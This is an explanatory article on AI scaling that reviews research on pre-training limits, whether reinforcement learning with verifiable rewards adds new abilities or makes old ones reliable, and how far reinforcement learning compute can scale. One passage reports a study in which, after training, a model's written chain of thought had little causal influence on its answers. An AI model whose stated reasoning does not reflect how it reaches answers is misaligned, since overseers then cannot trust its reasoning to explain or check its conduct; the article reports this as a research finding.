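All three companies have stopped disclosing the size of their datasets, according to the website Virtual Uncle. Independent estimates of training computation don't make up for the missing figures. Stanford HAI explains that when Epoch AI can't calculate a model's training computation from its hardware or design, it may infer the figure from benchmark scores. Researchers can't use such an estimate to test whether more computation leads to better scores, because the estimate already assumes that it does.

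DeepSeek reports that V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V4-Pro used about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took nearly three times the computation. So at least one leading developer was still enlarging its pre-training runs in 2026, though by much less than the tenfold and hundredfold increases between the early GPT models.

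### Data, money or architecture?

A more pessimistic summary came out on 10 November 2026 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the first of the new panel's 12 conclusions is that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains that new high-quality data is scarce and computation for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from scaling.

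This is compatible with Vinyals's claim and with OpenAI's record-sized run, because under the scaling law a company can carry out its largest run, get a real improvement and still find the next run much harder to afford. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. At present prices, none of them could afford a further hundredfold increase. The AI100 panel also doesn't predict stagnation, and concludes that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

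The evidence that money is a constraint is strong. It comes from the shape of the scaling curve and from OpenAI, which gave cost as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5. A shortage of text is plausible but harder to show, because the disclosed datasets are still several times smaller than the estimated stock, and the companies whose models might have run short publish nothing about their data. A change of priorities explains the timing better than either constraint. In 2025 reinforcement learning offered larger gains per dollar, so OpenAI went more than a year without a fully retrained base model. It then trained one and followed it with the largest run in its history, which suggests it did not believe pre-training was finished.

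None of this is good evidence of an architectural limit. At such a limit, the loss should stop falling even when a developer adds both parameters and fresh text. These companies have published no result showing that, but outsiders can't rule it out for the largest models because they don't have the losses.

A new architecture could still delay the point at which text runs out, but only if it learned more from each token than a transformer does. If it needed a tenth as much text to reach the same loss, the existing stock would last far longer. Learning more from less data is part of Sutskever's later case for new research.

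## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or make old ones more reliable?

How much reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on whether it adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If a base model solves a problem in one of 50 attempts and RLVR raises that to 45 of 50, the training has made an existing ability reliable. This kind of improvement stops once the model reliably solves every problem it could previously solve occasionally. If RLVR can also teach a model to solve problems it had no realistic chance of solving before, the gains could continue beyond that point.

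A model's score from single attempts rises whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable. To distinguish the two, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Software draws each attempt separately, so the chance that all k fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

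pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A test's pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in the test. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve each with probability 0.02 per attempt. After training, it might solve one with probability 0.9 and never solve the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
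| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

After training, the model reliably solves one problem but never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, it scores more than 20 times as high as it did before training. With 256 attempts, it scores half as high, because extra attempts can't help on a problem it never solves.

In real experiments nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

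pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If one attempt in four is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, and the estimate is 0.5.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. Its mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six tests that ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American competition. Other experiments covered programming and questions about images. In most cases, the models made 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

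The models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead when given one attempt. The base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

For a closer look, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All scores below are percentages.

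| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the score at 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point, which could be noise, since a score on 821 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points. By 450 steps, the drop was 5.2 points. Over the same period, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. The model was increasingly learning those 2,000 training problems specifically, so some of the lost breadth may come from training too long on too few problems.

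The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six versions of the model, each trained with a different algorithm, scored between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at 256 attempts on the new problems, and three of them scored slightly above the base model. The abstract's claim that base models do better when allowed many attempts is therefore a little too strong for this experiment. RLVR raised the single-attempt score by 14 to 18 points but hardly changed the score at 256 attempts.

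Yue and colleagues also make the bolder claim that every line of reasoning the trained models use was already present in the base model. Part of the evidence is which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

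The other evidence is weaker. The researchers measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions, and it predicted them about as well as its own typical solutions. But this comparison used only two problems. It also averaged over all the tokens in a solution, so the base model could predict the text well overall and still almost never make the one choice on which the answer depends.

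Distillation, or training a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much larger R1, and the resulting model outperformed the original at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. The distilled model is the same 7-billion-parameter network with different parameter values, so the transformer architecture was capable of more than RLVR achieved in that experiment and was not what limited it.

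### Why training misses some problems and loses others

This is partly because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Yue and colleagues add that a language model can write an enormous number of different texts but samples almost entirely from those that pre-training made likely. Attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so the model has little chance of finding a new method.

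The experiment trained on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, so each problem got only about 230 attempts in total. If the model starts out solving a problem once in 500 attempts and that rate doesn't change, there is a 63 per cent chance that it never produces a correct solution to that problem during training.

That accounts for problems the model fails to gain, but not for problems it loses. A group of eight failures doesn't push the model towards a wrong answer, since it doesn't push the model at all. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the losses. It starts from what reinforcement learning would do with unlimited attempts and a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The ideal result would be

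p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

where p is the old probability of success, p′ is the new one and β sets how much the reward counts. If e^β is 100, a problem with p = 0.02 rises to 0.67. Even a problem with p = 0.0001 rises to about 0.01. Only a problem with a probability of exactly zero stays where it was, and nothing gets worse.

Real training departs from this ideal because it samples so few attempts at each problem. When p is 0.01, a group of eight contains no success 92 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters that produce the model's rare correct solutions to the hard one. If those updates make the correct solutions rarer, the solutions may disappear before training has rewarded one. If this explanation is right, the losses should occur mainly on problems that the base model solves occasionally, and Zhou reports that pattern in an experiment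 with 3,000 problems. A modified training method that held the model close to its original behaviour on such problems prevented most of the losses.

The argument is plausible, but the measurements need an independent check. Zhou gives an average of 654 lost problems in the occasionally solved group but only 201 in the whole set, and these can't both be right if both figures measure the same thing. Several scores from the first training run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although the two papers describe different batch sizes and training lengths. It would be unwise to count the experiment as a second, independent demonstration that RLVR narrows what a model can solve.

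### Longer training on more varied problems

Researchers at Nvidia suspected that most RLVR runs were too short and too narrow to reveal much. Their alternative was prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

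Long runs tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow set of answers too early. Training relies on differences between the model's attempts, so it has nothing to work with when they all look alike. To counter this, the team sampled with more randomness, dropped problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty eventually began to block useful changes too, so whenever progress stalled, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model.

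Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Some of the gain in puzzles came from better formatting. The original model repeatedly put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, even on simple arithmetic, and training soon corrected this. On harder puzzles, including some games, the model often made no real progress, which the team attributed to missing skills or background knowledge.

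These are average scores, so they can't show whether the model gained new abilities. ProRL's developers argued that it had. They thought base models keep up with models trained by reinforcement learning only in fields that pre-training covered well, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its researchers had also worked on *Scaling Up RL*, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

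For each question they recorded whether the model solved it at least once before training, after training, or both.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

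Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some gains and losses would occur by chance even without training. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a run of 1,000 attempts, and two runs of the same unchanged model will disagree about that question nearly half the time. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could well explain Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains, but it can't easily explain ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains. The losses are smaller in the larger models, but their developers also trained them differently, so size may not be the reason.

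ProRL's developers were partly right about the kind of task. Of the 48 questions that only the trained model solved, 39 were outside mathematics, and an earlier version still led the original model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts shown. More often, training made the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the original model succeeded on 12 per cent of questions with one attempt and the trained model on 96 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model succeeded on 28 per cent of questions with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the original, but with 1,024 attempts the original was ahead by 40 per cent to 30.

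ProRL started with a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, not a base model in the strict sense. The Qwen model had already learned to imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning, so some of what R1 learned in its own training would count here as an ability the Qwen model had from the start.

### Building hard solutions from easy steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that making old abilities more reliable can itself create new ones. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the whole problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). It can now sometimes solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having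 learned any new kind of step.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of algebra that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data, with rules based on, for example, a Rubik's cube and an Enigma machine. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five steps. After training, the models solved some longer problems that they had previously failed. Their success rates on the longer problems also correlated with the product of their success rates on each step, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Like other researchers, they found that training raised the models' average performance but made them worse at some problems.

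Wang and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR creates new capabilities depends on how they define a capability. They treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if it succeeds in fewer than about 2.3 per cent of attempts, because a model with a higher rate would probably succeed at least once in 128 attempts. By that rule, the base model in the two-problem example above can solve neither problem, although it would almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. A model that solves the five-step problem 0.24 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance within 1,024. Wang and colleagues would say that training gave this model a new capability, whereas Yue and colleagues would say that the model already had it.

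The argument is about more than wording, though. On a 20-step chain, the untrained model's chance of success falls to 0.3²⁰, about one in 30 billion, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a solution. The trained model would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, which is rare but well within the range that researchers sample. If composition works as well over long chains as over short ones, plain RLVR can enable a model to solve problems that its base version would fail at any practical k in a pass@k test. However, the experiments stop at five steps, and real problems rarely divide into independent steps that a program can check.

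In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve each one, up to 256. They chose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten just within it and ten just beyond it. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a suitable range of problems. They ran this cycle three times, measuring the model's ability again each time.

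Training with a few worked solutions raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The gain is large for so few examples, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve, because the worked solutions brought in reasoning from outside. The result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. It also suggests a practical approach in which a teacher supplies the first correct solution to problems that would otherwise give no training signal, and reinforcement learning then makes the model solve them reliably.

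### What changes inside a solution

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the places in a solution where the trained model's choices matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with RLVR, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then built a hybrid that generated solutions with the base model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token.

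The base and trained models chose different tokens at only about 4 per cent of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's score to 18.4 per cent, achieving nine-tenths of the gain from training. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain.

The rest was harder to imitate. Trained models often write "Wait" before they check their work, but when the researchers inserted that word by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of successful solutions, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words not obviously connected to checking or reflection. In one solution, the hybrid added 404 and 405, then borrowed a "Wait" and began checking for double counting. The skill seems to be choosing the right moment, which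 a rule about particular words can't capture.

With more attempts, the hybrid did something neither model did alone. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved in a separate, larger run.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model had caught up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. The hybrid scored about 6 points higher than both. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model isn't quite, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The ordering at 256 attempts was the same for an 8-billion-parameter pair.

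So the trained model's better decisions can be separated, at least in part, from its tendency to give similar answers every time. The trained model's own pass@256 understates how useful the training was. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created lines of reasoning the base model lacked, because the hybrid mixes two models and no finite number of attempts can list everything a model might write. The hybrid also has to run both models at every token, which makes it a research tool rather than a low-compute way to get better answers.

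### Which disagreements are real?

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Plain RLVR on mathematics raises the single-attempt score a lot but hardly changes the score at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues with Qwen3, and Cai and colleagues on average across five models from three families.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues measured an average change of −0.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2. The clearest losses come from Yue and colleagues' longer run on 2,000 problems and from the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models. Training length can't fully explain the losses, because ProRL trained on a far larger and more varied set of problems and still lost more than it gained. The studies also differ in the range of tasks and the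 number of attempts, and none varied these factors one at a time across several model sizes.

Three of the apparent contradictions have simpler explanations. ProRL's new successes were mostly outside mathematics, while Yue and colleagues tested mainly mathematics. Wang and colleagues require a much higher success rate before they count a model as able to solve a problem, and Cai and colleagues added a teacher.

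None of the experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leading developers also train their models on long tasks with tools, in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of training could get past the base model's limits, because the environment supplies information the model couldn't have produced by itself. Outsiders can't repeat the pass@k comparison on the strongest closed models, because they would need access to the base model as well as the finished one.

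### Is one success in a thousand an ability?

Pass@k becomes a less reliable measure of ability as k grows, because a model has more chances to guess the right answer. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right answer within 256 attempts, a 64 per cent chance within 1,024, and a 99.97 per cent chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93 per cent of AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83 per cent for the trained model. Those figures alone are weak evidence of either model's mathematical ability.

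The base model also benefits more from lucky guesses, because it gives a wider range of answers and so has more chances to hit the right number by accident. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers on average and the trained model gave 8.0. Luck is less likely to explain the hybrid's lead over the base model, since the hybrid solved more problems despite giving slightly fewer different answers.

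To check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On the school-level test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 very hard problems it answered correctly. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could guess without any reasoning, the count was five out of six, with one unclear case left out. The trained model did about as well on both. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' reach in mathematics, but not all of it.

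A model can also reach a correct answer without relying on the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's chain of thought short at successive points and measured how much its answer depended on the missing part, before and after RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them the chain of thought affected the answer less after training, and on 18 it ended up with almost no influence. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model. On puzzles where the written reasoning was neither influential nor informative after training, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. Higher accuracy after RLVR therefore does not always mean a greater ability to reason, whichever value of k researchers use.

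Even if every success is sound, its value depends on whether someone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 1,000 times and keep the one program that passes. Someone with a medical or legal question usually can't check answers this way. One substitute is to take the model's most common answer. On average across the four years of AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, the base model found the right answer to 30 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, but the most common of its 16 answers was right for only 17 per cent. The trained model's most common answer was right for 26 per cent.

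Rare successes are also hard to combine. Suppose a task has two difficult steps and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. With a checker for each step, it needs about 2,000 attempts on average, but with a checker for only the finished result, it needs about a million. Reliability makes longer work possible, so making old abilities more reliable can determine whether a model can do a job at all. The pass@k results still matter for predicting the future of RLVR, because the training builds on the base model's rare successes.

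### Results on unsolved mathematical problems

Unsolved mathematics problems offer another test of novelty, since a model can't have memorised a published solution. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the official run. That is a low rate, but the two solutions show that a system built on current methods can sometimes go beyond what people had already worked out.

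In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger body of work: 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument. A proof that passes can't be a lucky guess, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim and judge whether the result is new or important. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established discoveries.

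Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Pre-training also contributed to Astra's abilities, and a system that works on open problems may also rely on tools and many attempts. To isolate the effect, OpenAI could give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts, and use Lean to check the proofs. If the base model eventually found the same proofs, reinforcement learning would have made it possible to find them in fewer attempts. If it found none, even after far more attempts, that would be better evidence of a new ability than any of the experiments on small models.

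## How much further can more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning go?

A developer can spend more computation on a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning, which is a one-time cost, or by having it reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every use. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared the returns in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) and concluded that reinforcement learning would soon be too expensive to scale much further. He had no inside figures, so he worked from charts published by OpenAI and other companies.

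### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. Both graphs showed compute on a logarithmic axis covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, the score rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning, and from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference compute. The points in each graph lay close to a straight line, but the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep.

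On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent took two tenfold increases in inference compute, a factor of 100. With reinforcement learning, it would take about four, a factor of 10,000. That figure is rounded up, because a gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points for each, so 60 points would take about 3.6 of them, a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 7,400.

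Ord found a similar trade-off when comparing finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning to train o3 as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's scores. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on a set of hard science questions. This would fit the same pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the pattern.

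He then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training compute. If three tenfold increases in inference compute give the same benefit as six in reinforcement learning compute, an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

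### Why the early increases were cheap

Developers could still afford large increases because they had started from almost nothing. In the table, pre-training takes 1 unit of computation.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Effect on the total of ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | × 9.2 |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. Training took about 9 per cent more computation, but users could get the same results with a third of the tokens. For a company with millions of users, that saves much more computation than the extra training used. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11.

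Cost may rise even more steeply than computation, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs assume that chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent during pre-training. Suppose the two stages start with equal amounts of computation, and each calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold would then raise the total cost from 3 units to 21, a factor of 7.

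A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that the amount of reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about half a million, which nobody could pay for. He expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from it would no longer be cheap.

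### How much a model can learn from a pass or a fail

Ord had given a reason for the poor returns in an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail reward tells the model very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, the most it can be. When p is 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, because the model almost always passes and the result is no surprise.

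Pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are easier to guess than that, and Ord estimates that each one carries about 3 bits for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. That works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token if the model writes 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token if it writes a million.

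DeepSeek's R1 got far less information from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, but the amount of information can be a misleading guide to how much a model improves. Epoch AI estimates that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 200 million attempts, which provide at most one bit each, or 25 megabytes in total. Its base model, V3, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each contain more than 200,000 times as much information. Yet reinforcement learning helped turn V3 into a model with scores close to o1's.

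The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a model improves, as Ord's essay acknowledges. Much of what a model learns from the web is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas a pass or fail is always relevant to the task. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. But the shortage of information does get worse as tasks get longer, because a month-long project with a single pass or fail at the end would teach the model at most one bit.

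### How far can Ord's figures be trusted?

Ord's comparison uses a few lines from one company's charts, OpenAI's, mostly showing results on one mathematics exam. Both of the original lines come from the same exam, so the ratio of their slopes is more trustworthy than either slope alone, but it could be quite different for programming or law. Ord argues that other companies can't be getting much better returns, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, since outsiders don't know how much each company spent on its models.

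Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that extra inference compute often seems the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it questions the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of its original chart and better training methods can change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget. In one published comparison, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm described in the first section, though the comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

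Even a modest change in the slope has a large effect because the slope determines an exponent. If better methods doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the increase needed for a GPT-sized improvement would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold.

The conversion from inference to pre-training is the least secure part of the argument. One of the two studies behind it dates from 2023, before reasoning models existed. The other, by Andy Jones in 2021, used board games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe Jones's study, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), as work on the game-playing program AlphaZero in two-player games. They trained agents in two video games themselves and could predict the results of much larger runs. But in one game the best network size didn't grow steadily with computation,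 and they argue against expecting such scaling laws in every environment.

Even if all of these objections are right, once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pre-training, increasing it tenfold would require several times as much total training computation, whatever the slope.

### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can't continue past 100 per cent, so at some point it has to bend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

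R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that pass, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, has an asymptote of 60, and reaches the halfway point at 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 40 per cent at 2,000 GPU-hours, 56.4 at 20,000 and 59.6 at 200,000. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the next adds 3. A developer who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would see the score rising well and have little idea that it would soon level off.

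The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and checked whether it predicted the rest. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

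Changing the training method moved the asymptote. In one experiment, calculating the network's final layer with more digits raised this apparent ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing the architecture. Large training runs use one group of chips to generate attempts and another to update the parameters. The two groups run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors can seriously harm training. The extra digits reduced the mismatch.

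Other changes also raised the asymptote:

- a different formula for the training objective, which determines how strongly each token affects the update
- more problems in each batch, although this made early progress slower
- room for longer answers, up from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, which also slowed early progress
- a larger model, since Scout's asymptote was much higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning

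Some choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the asymptote. The clearest example was a pipeline that sends updated parameters to the chips that generate responses as soon as the parameters are ready, so that fewer chips sit idle. How the algorithm scales rewards made little difference to the speed or the asymptote.

This division is only approximate. Khatri and colleagues list the choice and order of training problems among the factors that mostly affect speed, but in one experiment the asymptote rose when they stopped repeating problems the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time. When they removed single components from their finished method, ScaleRL, the asymptote usually barely changed. Even removing the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped Scout. Three repeat runs gave a margin of error of about 2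 points for the asymptote, so smaller differences could be noise.

An asymptote of 0.61 is therefore a limit for one model, trained in one way on one set of problems. It can't be the limit of the transformer architecture, because other transformers in the same study exceeded it.

### Later fits disagree about the ceiling

Research published in 2026 makes it doubtful that anyone can find the ceiling early in a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps and fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear law, under which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted extremely well and were often almost indistinguishable. The team then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the total computation.

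The result depended on the training data. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, also trained on 5,000 programming problems, began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better. Both runs started from the same network, so the architecture alone can't explain why one levelled off. But there was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be noise. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

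*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is more cautious than Khatri and colleagues. It argues that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without a run long enough to reach it, and it uses a straight line to describe results before that point. The two positions can be reconciled. Khatri and colleagues showed that their curve can predict the results of using two or three times more computation, which is useful to a developer planning the next run. Predicting where the curve will end after a thousandfold increase is much harder.

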